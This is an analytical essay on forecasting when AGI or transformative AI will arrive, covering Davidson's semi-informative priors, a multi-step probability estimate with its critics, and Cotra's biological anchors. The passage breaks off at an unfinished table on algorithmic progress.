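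The next table shows how much this choice matters. The first three columns follow Davidson's calculations, and the last applies the same formula to the ten years after 2026.

| First-trial probability | AGI within 100 years of 1956 | AGI by 2036, from 2020 | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/200 | 33% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
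| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/500 | 17% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/2000 | 5% | 0.77% | 0.48% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.52% | 0.32% |

At the bottom of the table, halving the first-trial probability nearly halves the forecast. At the top it makes less difference, because the failures so far lower a high starting probability more than a low one. If the other inputs stay the same, the 2020 forecast cannot go much above the 20% that Laplace's rule gives, however high the first-trial probability is.

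These classes are also too coarse to reflect small changes in the milestone's definition. AGI that matches the best professional could arrive many years after AGI that matches a typical one, but both are ambitious goals of the same field and would probably get the same 1/300. Davidson lists this among the framework's weaknesses.

### Why the other inputs matter less

In the formula 1/(N + n/v), the number of virtual successes and the start date affect only n/v, which is a small share of the total when N is large. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she first gave rain a 1/2 chance each day, her estimate is now 1/12. If she started at 1/50, it is now 1/60, and miscounting the days would hardly change it.

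The same is true of AI. Seventy failures lower Laplace's estimate from 1/2 to 1/72, a 36-fold drop, but they lower a starting estimate of 1/300 only to 1/370, and one of 1/3000 only to 1/3070.

The number of virtual successes represents how sure someone was of the first-trial probability. Suppose they started at 1/100. With 10 virtual successes, 100 years of failure lower the estimate only to 1/110. That seems too small a change, since 100 straight failures have just a 37% chance if the true yearly rate is 1/100. With 0.1 virtual successes, 50 years of failure lower the estimate to 1/600, which seems too large a change for a fairly unsurprising event. Davidson finds values between 0.5 and 1 most reasonable and mostly uses 1.

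Davidson credits Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report together, with connecting the number of virtual successes to reference classes. A forecaster should use many virtual successes when one class is clearly relevant and its members all took about the same time, and few when, as with AGI, there are several loosely relevant classes that disagree.

| First-trial probability | 0.1 virtual successes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
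|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.93% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

These are the chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020. For the ten years after 2026, using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 lowers the central estimate from 2.6% to 2.2%.

Even the table's gap between 8.9% and 6.4% slightly overstates the effect of using fewer virtual successes. Davidson chooses the first-trial probability by asking how likely success is within 50 or 100 years, and with fewer virtual successes that probability must be higher to give the same answer. Someone who wants roughly even odds within the first century would pair 1 virtual success with 1/100, and 0.5 with about 1/50. Those pairs give forecasts of 8.9% and 8.0% for 2036.

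The start date works similarly. Besides 1945, 1956 and 2000, Davidson tries 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols, and 5000 BC, for anyone who thinks people have been trying to automate their work since society began.

| Start date | AGI by 2036 if first-trial probability is 1/50 | If 1/100 | If 1/300 | If 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
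| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the choice among the modern start dates hardly matters. Moving the start from 1956 to 2012 raises the forecast for the ten years after 2026 only from 2.6% to 3.1%, whereas it more than tripled Laplace's forecast. A late start makes a large difference only if the first-trial probability is also high, and someone who thinks deep learning was a fresh and much more promising beginning might well choose both.

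The last row's case for scepticism depends on counting a year in ancient Mesopotamia as a full trial. Davidson corrects this by giving less weight to years with less activity. He tries measuring activity by world population, by economic growth, and by technological progress, which he approximates with growth in French income per person. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as 168, 220 or 139 modern years, respectively. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast for 2036 is about 3% instead of 0.22%.

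An early start date also has the same effect as a lower first-trial probability. Someone who starts in 5000 BC at 1/100 and counts 139 failures before Dartmouth has exactly the same beliefs in 1956 as someone who starts that year at 1/239. A forecaster therefore doesn't need to settle when humanity began trying to build AI.

### How much seventy years of failure can show

A common argument for long timelines is that people have promised AGI for decades and it has not arrived. Davidson's framework can measure how strong this argument is.

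Laplace's rule is a useful extreme case because it starts with a 1/2 chance of success in the first year, and only years of failure lower that estimate. After 64 years of failure, it still gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. It would take nearly a thousand years of failure to bring the chance for the next ten years below 1%. Adding all of history since 5000 BC, weighted as above, only reduces the 20% to between 5% and 7%.

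Now take someone who starts with a 1/1000 chance of AGI per year and in 2020 gives it a 1.5% chance by 2036. If they had ignored every failure since 1956, they would have said 1.6%, so almost all their scepticism comes from their starting estimate rather than from the track record of AI research. To persuade anyone else, they need to explain why they started so low.

A forecaster can avoid this by assuming very few virtual successes, which makes the estimate fall sharply with failure. With 0.1 virtual successes, a starting chance of 1/100 per year leads to just a 2% chance of AGI by 2036. This forecaster must have believed in 1956 that AGI was probably either very easy or extremely hard, with little in between, so that the first few decades of failure ruled out "very easy" and left only "extremely hard". Davidson finds no justification for this belief in the evidence he allows himself, but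 it is not absurd, and a reader who holds it can reasonably treat the failures as strong evidence.

Failure is much stronger evidence against extreme optimism. Davidson shows this by starting with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. After 64 failures, that probability rises to 23% if the first-trial probability, assuming AGI is possible, was 1/300, but to 67% if it was 1/10. He thinks so large a shift is implausible and takes it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

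### Was there ever a first trial?

The researchers at Dartmouth in the summer of 1956 could not have built AGI because they lacked the computers, the data and most of the ideas. It is therefore unclear what it means to call that year a trial with a 1 in 300 chance of success. In the forum discussion of *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a commenter points out that Edison's own attempts at an invention took far less time than everyone's attempts put together, and considers a constant chance "not at all reasonable" over the longer span.

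Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it doesn't matter much. For example, if AI research had no chance of producing AGI in its first ten years, counting from 1966 instead of 1956 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.3%.

He also tries a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. The chance of having all of them is tiny at first, climbs for a few decades and then slowly declines, a much more believable pattern. To keep the comparison fair, he holds the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because probability shifts from the early years to later ones. A version in which the achievements must come in order is also within a factor of two of the simple model after about 50 years.

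This reply depends on the isolated person not knowing how many achievements are still missing. For all she knows, only one remains. If she learned that three independent ones remained, and applied Laplace's rule to each, the chance of completing them all by 2036 would be 20% cubed, or 0.8%. Full independence is a strong assumption, since progress on one part of AI often helps with others, but the example shows how much a little knowledge of the field could change the answer. Davidson deliberately excludes such knowledge. He claims only that, for a person without it, using a more realistic model would not change the forecast much, and the calculations support that.

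### Other classes the reviewers proposed

The academic reviewers of Davidson's report were Hájek and Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joe Halpern. Hanson opens his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so readers have to search for them. The most important assumption to look for in Davidson's report is the 25% chance of success within a century.

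Reviewers also suggested reference classes that Davidson had not used, including hard business problems, the gradual automation of jobs, and the time between an idea and its realisation. He says he is not sure what first-trial probabilities these would produce. For the last class, the two examples he mentions lead to forecasts for 2036 that differ more than tenfold. About a century passed between Charles Babbage's designs for a mechanical computer and Alan Turing, which suggests a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a forecast of 8.9%. More than two thousand years passed between the ancient Greeks and the Wright brothers, which suggests a first-trial probability below 1/2000 and a forecast under 0.8%.

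Another proposed reference class was ambitious ancient dreams, such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. If AGI belongs with these, 1/300 is far too high. Davidson replies that such comparisons call for different inputs. Alchemy needs a much earlier start date, because alchemists worked for centuries before anyone tried to build AGI, and no serious field pursues most of the other dreams. Human brains also come close to proving that AGI is possible, because they already have general intelligence. These are good reasons to separate AGI from teleportation, but they would have been less help in 1850 to someone judging whether people could reach the moon. Birds showed that flight was possible, but nothing had shown that space travel was, and no scientific field was working on it.

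A constant chance per calendar year still treats 1970, when AI was a small field with slow computers, as just as good an opportunity as 2026. Davidson addresses this by defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the number of researcher-years, or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system, instead of as a year of research.

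## Counting research effort and compute instead of years

If AI research grows by 11% a year, the total amount ever done multiplies more than fivefold in sixteen years, but counting calendar years gives those sixteen years the same weight as any other sixteen. Davidson therefore repeats his calculation with two other units. In one, a trial is a 1% rise in the total number of years that researchers have ever spent on AI. In the other, it is a 1% rise in the computing power, or compute, used to develop the largest AI system so far. As of 2020, his central estimate for the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute.

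### Research effort

Davidson counts percentage rises because of a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ.

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ideas easier to find and negative if they make them harder to find. Jones argued that φ must be below 1, because the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly steady rate. With φ at 1 or above, that rate would have increased.

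If R is the total number of researcher-years so far, solving the equation gives

A = k × R^(1/(1 − φ)),

where k is another constant. Each 1% rise in R therefore improves the technology by the same percentage, however advanced it already is. With φ at one half, for example, the improvement is 2.01%. Davidson adds the assumption that every 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This suits someone whose uncertainty about the research required spans several powers of ten. He rejects the simpler idea of counting each researcher-year as one trial, because in a field that keeps growing exponentially, even a thousand years of failure would leave the forecaster just as hopeful about the next year.

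Davidson converts the yearly first-trial probability into one for the new unit. He assumes that a typical research field grows 4.3% a year, the average growth rate of the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. He then sets the new probability so that a field growing at that rate gets the same forecast as it did when the trials were calendar years.

AI has grown faster than that. Davidson's preferred measure is the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which rose by 11.4% a year over two decades. At 11% growth, each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half typical years of trials. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 then count as 159 trials and the following 16 as 40. With a yearly first-trial probability of 1/300, equivalent to 299 virtual failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Counting two and a half times as many trials only doubles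 the estimate, because it adds past failures as well as future opportunities.

Both growth rates are uncertain. Davidson's sources give estimates of AI research growth from 3% to 21% a year, which would produce forecasts of 3.2% to 11%. Small fields may typically grow faster than American research as a whole. If the typical rate is 8.6%, the high end for individual fields, the 8% forecast falls to 5.1%.

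A bigger worry is that this adjustment may count some growth in research effort twice. Davidson warns against raising the yearly probability for fast-growing research if that growth already influenced the choice of probability, and says he tried to avoid doing so. But his historical examples include nuclear power and the moon landing, which came out of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, where effort grew far faster than 4.3% a year. If such cases are part of why 1/300 seems reasonable, the 4% already reflects some of the growth used to raise it to 8%.

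### Compute

The compute version assumes that larger training runs drive AI progress. To get a first-trial probability, Davidson needs a conversion rate between compute and research. He takes it from an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled in the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. He notes that this may undervalue research, since researchers also contribute in ways the test doesn't measure.

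The count starts from the compute one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020, compute had become cheaper by 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. That run therefore used nearly 18 orders of magnitude more compute than the starting point, and these count as failed trials because none produced AGI. Davidson's conversion from years to compute turns the yearly 1/300 chance of AGI into an even chance within the first 27 orders of magnitude.

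For 2036 he assumes that compute will be a hundred times cheaper than in 2020 and that the largest run will cost either $100 million or $100 billion. Together, the lower price and the spending add 3.3 orders of magnitude of compute in the first case and 6.3 in the second. With a $100 million run, the chance of AGI is 3.3/(27 + 18 + 3.3), or 7%.

| First-trial probability per year | Calendar years | Researcher-years, growing 11% a year | Compute, $100 million run by 2036 | Compute, $100 billion run by 2036 |
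|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 13% | 11% | 20% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 7.9% | 7.0% | 13% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 5.5% |

The exchange rate between compute and research strongly affects sceptics' forecasts. Someone with a first-trial probability of 1/3000 gives AGI by 2036 a 0.5% chance when counting years. If the largest run reaches $100 billion, the same person's forecast is 8.1% when one doubling of compute counts as much as one doubling of research, and 1.1% when it takes ten doublings of compute to match one of research.

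On these figures the central estimate for compute is about 10%. Davidson reaches 15% by averaging in three other versions, which rely on estimates of the computation done by brains and by evolution and give 12%, 18% and 22%. The 18% and 22% versions start counting at about the compute needed to run a human brain for two weeks. AI developers passed that level shortly before 2020, so these versions include hardly any failures. Most of the rise from 10% to 15% therefore comes from a later start date, which matters much more here than it did with calendar years.

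### What developers actually spent

Davidson's overall estimate assumes that the largest training run will cost $1 billion by 2036. Training costs passed his conservative figure of $100 million within about two years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost around half a billion dollars to train and used about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

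That is a rise of 3.2 orders of magnitude in five years, almost as much as the conservative assumption allowed for sixteen. The central assumption allowed a rise of 4.3 orders of magnitude, and developers had reached about three quarters of that by mid-2025.

Those increases do not raise the forecast, because each now counts as a trial that failed to produce AGI. If the largest training run in 2036 still uses the compute implied by Davidson's $100 billion assumption, only 3.1 orders of magnitude of growth remain, and the chance of AGI by then is about 6%, down from about 12% as of 2020. For the forecast to stay near 12%, compute would have to keep growing at its 2020–25 pace for another ten years. Even if compute became a hundred times cheaper, the final run would cost more than ten trillion dollars.

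The compute version also accounts for better algorithms only through the exchange rate. If developers stopped enlarging their biggest runs but made each operation ten times more useful, the model would count no trials and assign zero probability to AGI arriving.

### Combining the three units

| Unit of effort | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
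| Compute | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Davidson finds research effort and compute more informative than calendar years but also more speculative, and weights all three equally. Allowing for fewer virtual successes lowers the compute estimate to 13%, and the average of 4%, 8% and 13% is about 8%. Averaging the low and high ends in the same way gives a range of 1.5% to 16%.

Davidson thinks the proper method is slightly different, because a forecaster who is unsure which unit is right should also treat the absence of AGI so far as evidence about which one is right. He gives the example of a button that either has a 50% chance of making a sound each time it is pressed or never makes one. Someone who gives the two possibilities even odds can be at most 50% confident of ever hearing a sound. But if they keep those odds after every silent press, they give each press a 25% chance, which adds up to a 58%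 chance of a sound within three presses. To avoid this contradiction, they need to shift weight towards "never" after each silent press.

For AI, this means giving more weight to the units under which the absence of AGI so far was more likely. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting calendar years gave an 82% chance of no AGI by 2020, while counting researcher-years gave 65%. Davidson starts with 30% on each unit and 10% on AGI being impossible. Updating these weights gives him 7.5%, which he also reports as about 8%.

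| Setting | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on years, researcher-years, compute | 50%, 30%, 0% | 30%, 30%, 30% | 10%, 40%, 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late start date | None | 15% | 80% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 7% a year | 11% a year | 16% a year |
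| Largest training run by 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson describes the low and high settings as quite extreme, because each shifts several largely unrelated inputs in the same direction. He set the weights by intuition. The 7.5% figure is close to the simple average, so the method of averaging matters little, but both calculations depend on the same judgements about the first-trial probability.

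### A forecast that falls as AI improves

The only AI result this framework takes into account is whether AGI has arrived, so until then it records only failures. Davidson calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%.

Much of that drop is expected, because a shorter window should contain less probability. If the 8% were spread evenly over sixteen years, the last eleven would contain 5.5%. Most of the rest of the drop comes from counting five more years as failures. The result would be the same if AI had not improved since GPT-3, even though AI systems now complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

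Davidson acknowledges that none of his definitions of a trial accounts for fields attracting more researchers because they are making progress. He expects investment to follow progress in much the same way, since a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier runs have paid off. But his model treats the period before such an investment only as a faster series of failed trials.

Davidson offered the 4.6% calculation as a simple adjustment for readers who believed that the state of AI in 2021 ruled out AGI within five years. He did not intend it to account for everything learned since 2020. He describes the prior as a starting point, so a reader who arrives at 5% should then ask whether the remaining evidence supports a higher or lower probability. He lists several kinds of evidence, including expert surveys (which in 2021 gave higher probabilities than his), Cotra's compute model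 (slightly higher) and economic trends (which could raise or lower the estimate).

He also lists the abilities of current systems. In 2021 he thought they were a reason to lower the near-term forecast, because AI was nowhere near being able to run a company, write a novel or do scientific research. Epoch AI, summarising the framework in 2022, also considered its near-term probabilities too high. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so its abilities have become a reason to raise the forecast.

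A probability of 4.6% is odds of about 1 to 21, so by Bayes' rule, raising it to 50% takes evidence about 21 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. The same evidence would raise a starting probability of 1% to only 17%. Users of Davidson's framework have to judge for themselves whether AI's progress since 2020 is evidence that strong.

Some funders used Davidson's prior as he intended, to decide how strong later arguments about AI timelines have to be. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, argued that transformative AI, or something equally momentous, is "somewhat likely this century" even before anyone examines the details of AI research. Others suspected funders of giving Davidson's estimate too much weight after better evidence was available. The forecasters who now expect the earliest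 dates barely need the prior. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast because of an estimate of how much AI is speeding up one company's research, and Davidson's framework has no input for such an estimate.

Some critics argue that the prior has already failed. Another ambitious goal of the field was to pass the Turing test, in which a machine converses so well that judges mistake it for a person. With the same inputs, the prior would have given only about a 1.4% chance of this happening in the five years after 2020, and language models did it in that time. But starting from 1956, the same prior gave a 19% chance of success by 2025, and events with a 19% chance happen often. This single miss is a good reason to raise the first-trial probability somewhat, and a better reason to use other evidence besides the prior.

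### AGI as a list of requirements

AGI might require many separate achievements, such as good planning, good memory and efficient learning. In Davidson's model, this assumption slightly raises the forecast, rather than lowering it as one would expect.

He keeps the chance of AGI within a century at 25%, so the first-trial probability is 1/300 for a single requirement, 1/100 for each of two, and 1/17 for each of ten. With two requirements, the chance of meeting both by a given year is the square of the chance of meeting one. This makes early success much less likely, with a 0.8% chance after ten years compared with 3.2% for a single requirement. The chance rises to 15.4% by 2020 and 20.0% by 2036. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance for the next sixteen years is (20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4), or 5.4%, compared with 4.2% for a single requirement.

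The forecast drops sharply instead if the forecaster knows that several independent requirements are still unmet. Davidson applies Laplace's rule to each:

| Requirements still unmet in 2020 | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Chance of AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

Because the model assumes the requirements are independent, meeting some of them doesn't change its difficulty estimates for the rest. If researchers had met 997 of a thousand requirements, the estimated difficulty of the last three would still be high. Davidson uses this example to show how strong the assumption is.

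In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders list ten necessary steps, estimate the probability of each given that the earlier ones succeed, and multiply. They give 60% to finding the necessary algorithms, 40% to AI that learns faster than humans do, and 16% to running costs below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work. The product of these three is 3.8%. Also requiring cheap, capable robots and a huge expansion of chip production lowers it to about 1%. The last five steps require that regulation, war, pandemics and other disruptions not cause too long a delay, which lowers the estimate to 0.4%.

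Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also use a harder milestone than Davidson's, which covers only cognitive tasks. Theirs requires AI to do nearly all human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They say they would have given higher probabilities for AI that is merely as smart as humans.

People have objected to this style of forecasting before, on the grounds that a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable, especially if it leaves out alternative routes. The statistician Nate Silver used six stages to dismiss Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* replies that it was premature to call this a general fallacy, because the case rested on two examples and only Silver's had clearly turned out wrong. That seems fair. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so any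 error has to lie in the stages or the probabilities assigned to them.

The most detailed critic on the forum thinks it lies in the steps. He compares the method to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average and answering 1/2^5, or about 3%, as though each one had to be above average. The true answer is 50%, because a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. Similarly, excellent algorithms can make up for expensive chips or clumsy robots. The authors reply that they multiplied *conditional* probabilities, which allow for dependence between the steps. The critic answers that this doesn't help if not all the steps are necessary.

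War and recession raise a related problem because they delay technology without making it impossible. Suppose a project faces five independent setbacks, each with a 30% chance of delaying it by three years. With no time to spare, it meets its deadline only if none of them occurs, a 17% chance. With five years to spare the chance is 53%, and with ten it is 97%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this, and their figures are for disruptions severe enough to push AGI past 2043. They expect little time to spare because, on their other estimates, AGI would come late in the period if it came at all. Their later numbers therefore depend on the earlier ones. A reader who is more hopeful about algorithms and costs should also raise the probabilities of avoiding derailment by war and regulation, since changing only the earlier estimates would leave the overall probability of AGI too low. Allyn-Feuer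 and Sanders have accepted that their 30% chance of a derailing war may be too high, since a world that had greatly expanded chip production would depend less on Taiwan.

The authors and the critic agreed that they disagreed mainly about how much AI would speed up AI research. If the speed-up is large, success at one step makes most of the others easier. The authors suggested that this was why the critic found their conditional probabilities too low and too independent, and he agreed. The evidence since 2023 favours the critic. AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories, and METR's central estimate is that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate.

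Some of the paper's estimates for individual steps have held up better than others. The 60% for algorithms now looks low, and for much of the programming that AI does, it already costs far less than $25 for each hour of human work it replaces. The paper argued that fast learning was unlikely because many tasks, such as driving, can't be simulated cheaply or scored automatically. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where automatic scoring is easy, much as that argument would predict. Robots remain the weakest point. The paper noted that plenty of people would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour but hardly anyone hires them to, which suggests that the machines themselves are not good enough and that smarter software alone would not fix them.

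Treating the first three steps as certain and leaving the rest unchanged raises the forecast from 0.4% to about 10%. Removing the requirement for robots, to match Davidson's definition, would raise it further. The low forecast therefore depended largely on three judgements about software and its running costs, made when GPT-4 was the best model available.

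## Biological anchors: the brain and evolution as yardsticks

Davidson counts compute as trials, which shows how much compute has failed to produce AGI but not how much would be enough. Cotra tried to estimate that amount directly in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, then worked out when a developer could afford that much.

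The second step can rely on trends in prices and spending, but the first has no trend to extend because nobody had trained a transformative model. The human brain was the only generally intelligent system available for comparison, so Cotra used the brain's computation, and the computation evolution needed to produce a brain, as yardsticks. Her reference class has only one member, and most of the uncertainty is about how to measure it.

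### Six guesses at the compute required

The lowest anchor is a human lifetime. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, and Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that matching the brain would take around 10^15 operations a second. Multiplying the two gives 10^24 operations, an amount developers passed by 2022. Cotra raised this figure about a thousandfold because a baby's brain starts with much that evolution has already worked out. She then raised her central estimate again, to 10^28. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a visual summary of the report, explains that lower figures looked wrong because engineers' devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because lower figures would imply that some existing AI systems had a good chance of already being transformative.

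The highest anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm. Over several hundred million years this adds up to about 10^41 operations.

Three anchors in between treat the problem as training a neural network about as powerful as the brain. Cotra allowed for a network ten times the brain's size, in case artificial ones are less efficient. The calculation is roughly

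training compute = operations per second of thought × seconds of thought per example × number of examples.

A "second of thought" is the time the model takes to process what a person processes in one second. The first factor comes from the brain, and the third comes from how much more data existing networks need as they grow.

The middle factor, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is how long training must run before it is clear whether a change to the model helped. It is about a second for predicting the next word, and could be months for running a company if only the final results show whether a decision was good. Cotra considered this her largest source of uncertainty and used three ranges: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years.

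A short horizon could be enough even for long tasks. As Karnofsky explained in his 2021 summary of the method, a model trained only to write a good next sentence can produce a whole essay by doing so repeatedly.

The last anchor also uses the brain's processing power but gives the network only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. It assumes a long horizon because evolution takes a long time to test each genome.

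| Anchor | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All of the above are much too low | – | 10% |

Epoch AI reports these weights. Swapping the short-horizon and long-horizon weights would still leave the middle of the distribution around the medium-horizon anchor. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, about 12 orders of magnitude less than that middle value.

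### When a developer could afford it

Developers can close that gap by spending more, buying cheaper hardware or using better algorithms. Effective compute combines all three. If an algorithm reaches the same capability with half the operations, each operation counts double.

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years until it was a million times lower, and algorithmic progress to halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year.

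Combining the growth rates with the anchors gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thought the model was too optimistic about the next few years, when regulation or other bottlenecks might cause delays, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when researchers would probably have found alternatives to scaling up 2020 methods.

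A much simpler calculation comes close to her median. If effective compute multiplies by g each year, crossing G orders of magnitude takes

G / log₁₀(g) years.

At Cotra's 2.5-fold growth, 12 orders take about 31 years, ending in 2051. (This ignores her ceilings and the burst of spending that she expected before 2025.)

Growth has been much faster than Cotra expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, uses John Crox's comparison of the forecast growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. In that comparison, Cotra's expected growth is 3.6-fold a year, probably because the figure includes the early burst, and actual growth is 10.7-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate.

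| Anchor | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 4.5 | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 8.5 | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 9.5 | 2037 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 11 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 13.5 | 2044 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 17.5 | 2051 | 2037 |

An error of a factor of a thousand in the anchor shifts the forecast by about five years at the slower growth rate and three at the faster one. This is why such strange guesses can still produce a usable forecast. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, even switching from the anchor based on one human life to the one based on all of evolution delays the forecast by only 13 years.

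### Where the prior enters

The weights in Cotra's table are her own judgments and are not determined by data. She chose which biological processes to consider, how much to trust each, and how widely to spread the probability around each central estimate. Together, these choices form a prior over the compute required. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the forum post announcing the report, she warned that many of the inputs were not precisely established and that the numbers were still changing.

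Removing the weights shows how much they matter. A person who knew only that the requirement lay between GPT-3 and evolution might give every order of magnitude in that range the same probability. The median of this distribution is near 10^32, so at Cotra's 2.5-fold growth the median date would be 2042, nine years earlier than the simple calculation gives with her weights.

Changing several inputs at once has a larger effect. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives Cotra's own estimates of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% on conservative settings, 18% on her best guess and 45% on aggressive settings. This range is wider than Davidson's 1% to 18% for AGI by the same year, even though Cotra used more information.

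The economist David Roodman objected to mixing the anchors at all. In an April 2020 review, later made public in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he mainly criticized the draft's "ecumenical" approach, preferring a single framework to a weighted combination of several. A comment there mentions the alternative of averaging estimates with more weight on the more precise ones.

Suppose the lifetime and evolution anchors are the only two, with equal weights and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude each. Mixing them produces a distribution with two peaks 13 orders apart and an overall standard deviation of about seven orders. Averaging them as independent measurements produces a single peak at 3 × 10^34 with a standard deviation of about two orders, which is far too narrow. The anchors are rival ideas about what training a mind involves, and if one of them is right, the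 truth need not lie between them. Cotra's mixture seems the better choice, although its result depends on weights that nobody can check.

A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* argues that this is an advantage, because people who think data is the bottleneck, for example, can move the distribution upwards and keep the rest of the model. The commenter compares the framework to a climate model, and thinks everyone should adapt it to their own views instead of averaging its output with other forecasts. That is a good argument for the structure, but two people who adapt it can still reach forecasts decades apart.

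### The rate of algorithmic progress

Alexander thinks one input caused most of the error. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI measured a threefold annual improvement. On a logarithmic scale, this gap accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth. Cotra predicted the rise in spending and the fall in hardware prices fairly well.

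She had also said that algorithmic progress was the component she had thought about least. Her main source was the ImageNet analysis that Davidson also used, which implied a halving every 16 months. She slowed this to two or three years for two reasons. Researchers could optimise directly for an image test, but they would have to use proxies to work towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in areas such as vision, language and movement.

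Both reasons were sensible, but the correction went in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. The ImageNet score was a frontier result by 2012 standards, but it soon became an easy target with few improvements left to find, while frontier AI had many more.

The next table keeps Cotra's assumptions about spending and prices and changes only the algorithmic rate.

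| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Basis | Years to cross 12 orders | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
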